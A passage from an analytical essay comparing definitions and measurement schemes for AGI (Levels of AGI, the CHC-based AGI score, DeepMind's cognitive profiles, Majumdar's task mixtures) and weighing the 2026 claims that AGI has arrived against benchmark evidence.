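From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English writing with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. This makes the standard stricter than a percentile of all adults. If one adult in ten can read music, a program at the 50th percentile of music readers would beat half of them and everyone who can't read music, which is 95% of adults.

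Few systems perform equally well at everything, so Morris and colleagues assign a general system the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, they judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models Emerging (level 1) overall. They also recommended that developers publish each model's full mix of levels along with the model.

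Morris and colleagues did not decide how many tasks count as "most". They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also fail at some things and still count as generally intelligent. The choice of cutoff can change how a system is classified. Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks and reaches level 4 on three of them, level 2 on five and level 1 on two. If level 2 or better on eight tasks is enough, the system is a Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best matches many older ideas of AGI. It is only an Emerging AGI if the cutoff is nine.

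Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. If learning were optional, a system that never learned anything after its release could still earn a high level. They call learning new skills essential to generality, so making it compulsory would fit their reasoning better.

### A score built from intelligence tests

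The task list that *Levels of AGI* lacks could come from psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without referring to research on testing it in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence.

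CHC theory comes from more than a century of test results. Psychologists gave people many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The result is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. One well-known division is between fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill they have built up.

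The broad abilities are related but distinct. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists fluid reasoning, working memory, processing speed and sensory processing among them. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten components and leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

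Each component is worth 10 percentage points, and the total is the "AGI score". A system with 100% would be an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
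| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
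| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each number is a sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the point for adaptation. The example task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had trouble with.

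Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but do not supply a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model. In August 2026, the project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a 2025 figure and a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

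CHC theory provides a list of human abilities, but not how much each should count in a machine. *A Definition of AGI* weights the abilities equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is only one of several reasonable choices. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. For example, planning a trip is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. The ratings in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* also draw on CHC theory but divide it very differently. Sensory and motor abilities make up half of a model's generality score, while memory and speed are left out because they belong to a separate comparison with human performance. In *A Definition of AGI*, memory and speed account for 40 of the 100 points.

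It is also uncertain whether the human groupings fit machines. CHC theory summarises how test scores vary from person to person, and AI models may vary in other ways. The pattern among models has also changed within a few years. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that on a set of four tests, a single statistical dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024. The figure fell to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

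The same paper warns about using human tests to predict what a machine will do. When researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests written for people, the order did not match how the models ranked by behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. A score on a human test may accurately record how a model did on that test but poorly predict its behaviour elsewhere.

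*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies a strength of the CHC approach. Psychologists fixed the domains before the argument about AGI began, so a developer can't choose only the favourable ones after seeing the results. But this definition treats breadth as coverage of the domains and doesn't require a system to carry its skills over to new conditions. The score therefore reflects the breadth of a system's present abilities much better than it reflects the extreme generalisation Chollet has in mind.

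### A profile instead of a total

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a second scheme, which has no total score. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, objected that earlier efforts did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. *A Definition of AGI* is open to the second criticism because it assigns points for tasks without comparing each result with those of a sample of people.

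Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Unlike the CHC list, theirs includes attention and social cognition as separate faculties, counts mathematics as part of a system's knowledge and problem solving, and leaves speed to a separate measurement because it depends partly on hardware.

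To assess a system, testers first give it many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages form the system's *cognitive profile*.

A system that falls below the human median on even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

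The paper's profiles are of three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and have been working with academic researchers to fill them. The framework is so far a plan for measurement, with no results for any real model.

Both schemes use human psychology to decide what to measure, but neither requires a machine to work like a human. Burnell and colleagues say they are interested in what a system can do, not how it does it. For example, they accept that a language model receives text as numerical codes, while a person has to see or touch the words. They require only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a machine could get the long-term memory it lacks from an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's settings.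 Such a module would earn the points for long-term memory without resembling any part of the brain.

### Which humans, and with what tools?

The three schemes use different people for comparison, treat tools differently and have different ways of dealing with uneven abilities.

| Scheme | People | Tools | Uneven abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) | Adults who have the skill in question | Undecided; may depend on the task | The level reached on most tasks |
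| *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Outside search can hide a weakness | Ten scores added together |
| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education | Built-in tools count as part of the system; people get the same ones | A separate percentile for each faculty |

None of these comparisons is with an ordinary individual. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents somebody highly proficient in everything they test, which a university degree doesn't guarantee. Burnell and colleagues use a sample of ordinary people, but their middle standard requires being above the median on all ten faculties. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten, or (½)¹⁰. Human abilities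 tend to go together, so the real share must be larger, but it is surely well below half. A machine could therefore fail this standard and still have a better profile than most of the people in the sample.

The human level also depends on the age of the people measured. According to Jolakoski and colleagues, people's processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19, while their accumulated knowledge can keep growing into old age. A sample of students would therefore set a higher standard for speed than a sample of retired lawyers, and probably a lower one for knowledge. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", because there is no reason to think that people are the pinnacle of intelligence.

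Tools make the comparison harder still. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a model can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. But they think separating a model from its tools will become increasingly impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They prefer to test the whole system and give people the same tools. They admit this is awkward, because the same model then seems more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

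The software used to test a model can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3, from Chollet's series of benchmarks, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also do worse, so the higher figure may be the fairer comparison with humans. The standard software is better for comparing models with one another because it treats every company's model the same way. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes a further set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in which the model could also write and run its own code.

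The user's skill can matter as well. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write prompts that produced its best pictures. Testers therefore have to decide whether to judge a system by the results a specialist gets or by those an ordinary user gets.

### Whether a strength can make up for a gap

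A system could outperform 99% of people on nine of ten abilities but forget everything at the end of each conversation. *A Definition of AGI* would give it a score of about 90%. In *Levels of AGI*, it could count as Exceptional if each ability accounted for a tenth of the tasks and performing this well on nine-tenths of them were enough for the rating. Its cognitive profile would show a serious weakness in memory.

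Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case. They say the missing memory would amount to "amnesia" and severely limit the system, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison doesn't fit their total, which is a sum, so even a complete failure in one area lowers it by only ten points. Multiplying the ten scores would fit better, but it would give GPT-5 a zero, even though many people found it useful. No single formula can be right for every purpose, because amnesia hardly matters when translating one letter but could ruin a month-long project.

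Developers can also work around gaps in a model's abilities. They can make up for poor long-term memory by giving the model a very long record of earlier work with each request, and can reduce invented facts by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They also argue that long records take a lot of computation to process and become inadequate for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

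People use workarounds too. Someone with a bad memory can keep a diary and hold down a demanding job. If capabilities are what matter, a workaround is a fault only when it fails, and testers can check whether it does by setting a task that lasts for weeks. Testing each ability separately still helps to explain why a system fails. But requiring a perfect score on every human ability for AGI would make human likeness part of the definition again, because it would exclude a machine that achieved the same results with a different set of abilities.

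### Whether "human-level" has a fixed meaning

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define anything, for two reasons. First, people differ in upbringing, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no official list of tasks or rule for combining abilities, so the phrase has no fixed reference point. Second, even if researchers agreed on a typical human, that person would be too specialised to count as general in any formal sense, a point similar to LeCun's.

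Majumdar proposes that every claim about AGI should specify four things: the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and the available resources, including time, computing power and tools. A system's generality is then its average performance over that mixture of tasks:

G = Σ (share of task *t* in the mixture) × (performance on task *t* within the budget), summed over every task *t*

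The mix of tasks in a test can change whether a system or a person scores higher. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 40% of childcare tasks, while a person succeeds at 80% of each. The person would score higher on a test with equal numbers of each, but the system would score higher if 90% of the tasks were office tasks.

| Mixture of tasks | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 90% office work, 10% childcare | 89.5% | 80% |
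| 50% office work, 50% childcare | 67.5% | 80% |

The system is above this person's level in the first row and below it in the second, although neither the system nor the person has changed. Majumdar therefore concludes that claims of AGI without such details are "not false but undefined".

The best reply to the demand for details is to supply them. Burnell and colleagues specify the sample of people, give them the same tasks and tools as the machine, and report a percentile for each faculty. "Human-level" can then mean "at or above the median of this sample, on these tasks, under these conditions", which is a claim that a test could refute. Doctors use "normal blood pressure" in a similar way. People's blood pressure varies, and a committee has to choose the cut-off, but the phrase is still useful because anyone can look up what it means.

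Majumdar's second reason is weaker against the schemes described here. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. take the range of human abilities as their target and do not claim that people can solve every possible problem. That target suits someone who wants to know whether a machine could take over people's mental work, though someone who wants a measure of intelligence that applies equally to people, machines and aliens will find it too centred on humans.

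The reply does not justify announcing that a machine has reached human level without specifying the people, tools and weights used in the comparison. These details do not matter when a system is far from the boundary. Stockfish, for example, has less than human breadth whichever ones a tester chooses. The system in the example is close enough to the boundary for the choice to matter, and an office manager and a nursery owner could reach opposite verdicts about it without either making a mistake.

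## The same systems judged by different definitions of AGI

If a different mix of tasks can reverse the verdict on a machine, a different definition of AGI can do so too. Seven definitions, from the oldest to some that people now cite, show how far the verdicts diverge:

- Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, described machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".
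- Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, with thoughts and feelings of its own.
- Legg means a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.
- OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Chollet, as Toner quotes him, means a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".
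- Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, look for breadth in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and the ability to take on a new task from instructions or a few examples.
- Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI", from Morris and colleagues, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

The table applies the definitions to five cases. The current model is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, running as an agent. The emulation copies an average adult's brain, runs at normal speed in a simulated body, and can still learn. The verdicts for the living adult ignore the requirement to be artificial. None of the definitions comes with a complete official test, so the verdicts are judgements about how the wording applies.

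| Definition | Watson, 2011 | AlphaZero | GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Emulation of an average adult | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | No | No | Probably not | Yes, with training | Yes, with training |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Legg | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Chollet | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
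| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Competent AGI" | No | No | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |

### Watson and AlphaZero

All seven definitions exclude both Watson and AlphaZero. Watson comes closest under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition because it covered a huge range of topics, but it had one task, worked only with text, and couldn't learn a new kind of question from a sentence of instructions. AlphaZero comes closest under Chollet's because it acquired its own skill, but it needed a huge number of practice games and could learn only games whose rules its programmers supplied. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add that training a program on many tasks doesn't make it general if its engineers chose all the tasks in advance.

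All seven definitions therefore exclude programs that do only one thing, such as filtering spam. That agreement was enough for a long time because, as Toner points out, people originally used the term to distinguish more general systems from such programs.

### Why an average adult can fail

The average adult doesn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody does this, because that work includes surgery, accountancy and roofing. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The emulation also fails, even if it runs a hundred times faster. It would finish a tax return sooner, but it would still know nothing about surgery without being taught.

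An average adult would struggle to meet the standard for "Competent AGI" because it compares them with people who have the skill in question. Suppose a test contains 40 everyday tasks, such as following a recipe, and 60 that need training, such as programming or speaking Finnish. Someone who reaches the required level on all the everyday tasks and five of the others passes 45 of the 100 tasks, which is not "most". The same person would pass a test made up only of everyday tasks.

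Gubrud's examples included piloting an aircraft and running a mine. An average adult can do neither without training, but could learn many such jobs. Nobody could learn them all in one lifetime, so the "yes" in the table assumes that a system qualifies if it could be taught any one of them. The emulation has an advantage because its owners could copy it and train each copy for a different job.

The only disputed table entry for the emulation is whether it has feelings. It would solve problems and govern itself as the original person did. Searle would deny that it felt anything, but someone who counts any suitable internal state as a worry would say that it worried.

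The human adult meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition only if we read it generously. The models they discussed could converse in dozens of languages, and few people can. But they distinguish general from narrow intelligence by the ability to do tasks that nobody planned for, and people have that ability.

An average adult meets Legg's definition almost by construction, but does not meet a later version of it. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, quotes Legg as requiring "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus complains that this changes the standard he and Legg had publicly set a year earlier. The new wording is harder to satisfy, at least for a human, because a typical person can't do better than typical human performance.

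### The evidence on late-2026 models

GPT-6.2 Astra clearly meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which they wrote with the much weaker models of 2023 in mind. Whether it meets the other definitions depends on more specific evidence.

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar games, so it bears most directly on Chollet's definition. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard software, the model scored 70.3%.

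Either figure is strong evidence that the model can learn new skills. Whether it learns them *efficiently* depends on whether its training text counts as experience. If it does, as Chollet thinks, the model has had far more experience than any person before the first game starts. But one could argue that pretraining is a machine's counterpart to evolution and that only practice on the new game should count, in which case the model looks about as quick as a person, or quicker. The scores can't be used to determine which way of counting is right.

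The most impressive results are in mathematics. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science, held that a certain kind of logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic presented its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI. Three years earlier, Morris and colleagues had rated language models as "Emerging" at mathematics. Anthropic's result came from a model it had not released, so these results don't all show what public models can do.

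Legg's definition concerns what ordinary people can do, so questions that hardly anyone gets wrong are more relevant to it than a proof that no mathematician could find for more than a century. *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google researchers (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), contains 544 such questions. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model also had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, the average for the five fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

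The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at everyday questions. But they show that the visual weakness Legg described in December 2025 had not disappeared. At the time, he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Someone who takes "can do" to mean "usually does" may say that the best models have reached minimal AGI early, while someone who takes it to mean "can be relied on to do" will say they have not.

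Reliability matters even more for the charter's "highly autonomous systems". A system with a 97% chance of getting each step right will complete only about 22% of 50-step jobs (0.97^50) if any mistake ruins the result. Real agents do better when they notice and correct their mistakes.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), an OpenAI post about the company's own research work, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is rapid progress, but the agents still completed fewer than half of these tasks, in a field where OpenAI has strong reason to make them good. The figures also cover only one kind of work.

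Much valuable work is physical. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a model best known for text, but no employer would accept that failure rate from a warehouse worker. The result also counts against the model under Gubrud's definition, which includes running factories and flying aircraft as well as planning and analysis.

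It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to include physical work. Morris and colleagues take the closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it did not. Physical tasks have disappeared from other definitions as well. Scientific American cites Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, and the later "coffee test", which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

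There isn't enough evidence to say whether the model is a "Competent AGI". It probably beats the median skilled adult at many written tasks, but nobody has published a comparison with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Under Pennachin and Goertzel's definition, the model easily meets the requirement to solve complex problems in many domains. It can also direct its own work for long periods, though a user usually sets its goal. The definition also includes having feelings, and nobody knows how to establish whether the model has them.

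### One company, several thresholds

OpenAI has used several definitions of AGI. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* cites a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI by the ability to generate $100 billion in profits. Sun also quotes a much looser definition from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which covers systems that tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity but doesn't define the term.

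GPT-6.2 Astra meets Altman's looser definition of AGI but probably not the charter's. The profit threshold could classify systems differently from both definitions. A narrow program that placed advertisements extremely well might reach it by earning $100 billion. A machine that could do every job in the economy would never reach it if its owner gave the machine away.

The difference affects how to read the company's statements. In September 2026, Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, but he gave no definition. That same month, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher in a post called *Research acceleration*, published two months before the post of the same title on the jagged frontier. The two statements are compatible if AGI means broad competence at a human level. They are harder to reconcile under the charter's definition, because a system that outperformed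 people at most valuable work would presumably be able to do AI research too.

### How uneven abilities pull the definitions apart

A system has *jagged capabilities* if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Toner argues that because of this jaggedness, a system can now meet one definition of AGI but not another, even though the definitions once seemed interchangeable. These definitions include learning efficiently, matching people at most mental tasks and doing most paid work. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met them all at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them.

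Models met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition by 2023 but probably still don't meet the charter's more than three years later. AI can overturn a central assumption of computer science while leading models struggle with pictures that most people find easy. People had long known that AI could gain abilities in an unexpected order. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Still, it was natural to expect that a system that could do research mathematics could also do the simple parts of a desk job.

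Performance can be just as uneven within a single occupation. In OpenAI's figures for October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. An employer who wanted the monitoring done might conclude that the AI had replaced a researcher, while a colleague who needed the serving code might find it nearly useless.

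Under definitions that require competence at *virtually all* human tasks, a model with jagged abilities qualifies only when its weakest ability reaches the human level, and by then its strongest abilities may be far beyond that level. The first machine to qualify as Legg's minimal AGI would therefore differ from a typical person. It would probably already be superhuman at mathematics by the time it learned to judge which of two cars in a photograph is bigger.

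### The claims that AGI has arrived

People have been making this claim since at least 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, recalls that Altman announced that September, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, and took it back within hours. Toner lists further claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, and Jensen Huang and Brockman added theirs in September 2026.

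Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the first detailed case. They compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and short of memory, but users could program it for any kind of calculation, and later computers improved on it without adding generality. Similarly, they argued that language models invented references and got sums wrong but could already attempt "pretty much any information task" that people can put into words.

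Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also divided the objections into two kinds. A *prescriptive* critic says that a system must work in a certain way to count as AGI, for example by manipulating symbols according to logical rules. An *empirical* critic says that a system built in another way won't succeed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive objections because they think passing a good enough test should be sufficient, and they would use test results to settle the empirical ones. The distinction is useful, and results since 2023 have weakened the empirical objections.

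The ENIAC comparison is weaker because a slow computer still reaches the right answer eventually, while a model that invents a court case has not done the legal research. Morris and colleagues make a similar objection. They agree that generality is crucial, but hold that a model doesn't yet perform well enough if its code or mathematics isn't reliably correct.

The most widely discussed claim is the San Diego researchers' *Nature* commentary of February 2026, whose lead author is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen. According to Johnson, Chen and his colleagues assess evidence in three tiers:

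- The "Turing-test" tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The "expert" tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- The "superhuman" tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that leading models had reached the expert tier, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much less evidence. The mathematical results of October and November 2026 are now relevant to the superhuman tier too, at least in that field.

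Much of the commentary replies to objections. It compares models making things up to people having false memories. It answers the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It answers the objection that models don't set their own goals by noting that an oracle that answered every question correctly wouldn't either. Another objection is that models need far more data than children. The reply, which Daily Nous' readers also discussed, is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but as an account of intelligence it rejects outright Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning.

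### The replies

Several philosophers replied on the Daily Nous page. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary first defines AGI by the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses the demand for bodily control as a bias in favour of humans. Story argued that if human abilities set the standard, it is odd to call it a bias to require one of them. Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the comparison with an oracle assumes without argument that it would not.

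Tim Maudlin used the old idea of a gigantic look-up table, which could give all the right answers without any intelligence, to argue that where an answer came from is part of the evidence for intelligence. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real, but a glance is much less reliable in a town full of people who make convincing wax fruit. Similarly, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a person but weaker evidence in a program trained on conversations.

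Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can support different conclusions in the two cases. But the look-up table shows only that a system without intelligence could, in principle, give good answers. It doesn't explain how a program could produce an algorithm that no human had known, since nobody could have put that answer in the table.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought. Engineers do know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text, and for Vannacci this explains the model's behaviour without any need to mention intelligence. But by the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience would remove the need to mention intelligence when explaining people's behaviour. If scientists one day traced every human sentence to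 the firing of particular neurons, it would be strange to conclude that nobody had been intelligent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the commentary mistakes high scores for flexible, reliable competence. In one experiment they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were trustworthy. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts. The consistency results from *Humanity's First Exam* give some support to this part of their argument.

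Other parts have aged badly. They argued that AI solved open problems in mathematics by recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open mainly because few people had looked at them. That last explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have studied. They also cited a 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Even if that estimate turned out to be right, it would be poor evidence that AI lacks general intelligence, because firms can be slow to adopt a capable machine.

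They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in new situations, and that people later weakened it to mean benchmark performance or economically useful work. That original meaning matches much of what Goertzel and Legg wrote. But Gubrud's definition, the earliest known, was already about replacing people in industry and war, so the economic reading is as old as the term.

Two other replies don't depend on benchmark results. Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI, or what language models can do without thought* describes intelligence as "an inner state that makes discernment possible". By that definition, outward success can't establish intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), published in October, argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that produces human intelligence. Opponents cite theorems showing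 that a large enough neural network can approximate an enormous class of functions. Those theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and they count against the argument only if a function in that class can capture what a mind does. Still, the impossibility argument has become harder to use to predict what machines will fail to do.

### Definitions that most people fail

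Chen objects to strict definitions mainly because they require machines to do what no individual person can. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," he told his university. This is a strong argument because people are the standard example of general intelligence. A definition that excludes most of them must be wrong, just as a definition of "bird" that excluded sparrows would be.

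By this test, OpenAI's charter does not define general intelligence, but it can still define a point worth watching for, when machines could take over most paid work. A government planning for unemployment needs to know when that is likely to happen, even though no single person could meet the standard. People who worry about catastrophic risks also have reason to set a high threshold, because the machines they fear could do things that very few people can. The charter's definition causes confusion mainly because it calls its threshold "AGI", which makes a machine that falls short of it seem to lack general intelligence.

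Defenders of a high threshold can also argue that one person is the wrong comparison. If a company offers a single model to replace a hospital's surgeons, pharmacists and accountants, the model should be compared with the whole staff. That is a fair way to judge what the model can replace, but matching one member of staff should be enough for it to count as generally intelligent.

A test could reduce the problem by giving the machine and an average adult the same training before comparing them. After a month of instruction, an average adult can do many jobs they would otherwise fail at, and a machine that couldn't learn from the same instruction would have a real deficiency. This comparison would also stop a model from outscoring the adult merely because it had read more.

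Chen's argument rules out some definitions, but it doesn't show that current models satisfy the ones that remain. An average adult meets Legg's original definition and Chollet's, but people dispute whether GPT-6.2 Astra meets either one.

### Facts and words

If two people knew what a model would do in every situation, including how often it would fail and how much practice it would need, and they still disagreed about whether it was AGI, they would probably be disagreeing about what "AGI" means.

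The record would settle many of the disputes about GPT-6.2 Astra. It would show how consistently the model handles easy pictures, whether it can learn a job over a month, and what share of paid work it can do without help. It would also show whether high scores carry over to unfamiliar conditions, which is the main factual question between Quattrociocchi's group and Chen's. Wang warns that when people say a system has a capability, they often mean that it has displayed one instance of it. More testing can correct this factual mistake.

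No one could determine from the record whether AGI has to match an average adult or an expert, whether it must be able to do manual tasks, whether a system that never sets its own goals can qualify, or whether pretraining should count as experience. These are choices about what to call AGI. People can have good reasons for them, but a better benchmark can't settle them. Because there is no agreed definition, Wang regards announcements that AGI has been achieved as "only personal opinions".

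Consciousness doesn't fit this division, because whether a machine feels anything seems to be a question of fact that no record of its behaviour would settle. Whether AGI requires feelings depends on how the term is defined. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig leave feelings out of their definition because finding out whether a system has them would not change how well it does any task.

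## What the disagreement over AGI causes, and the proposed remedies

The definition of AGI has practical consequences. Small changes in wording have moved researchers' forecasts by decades, and for almost seven years some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

### One forecast, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey included two questions about full human-level automation. One, with 1,714 answers, concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, concerned "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation*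 better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
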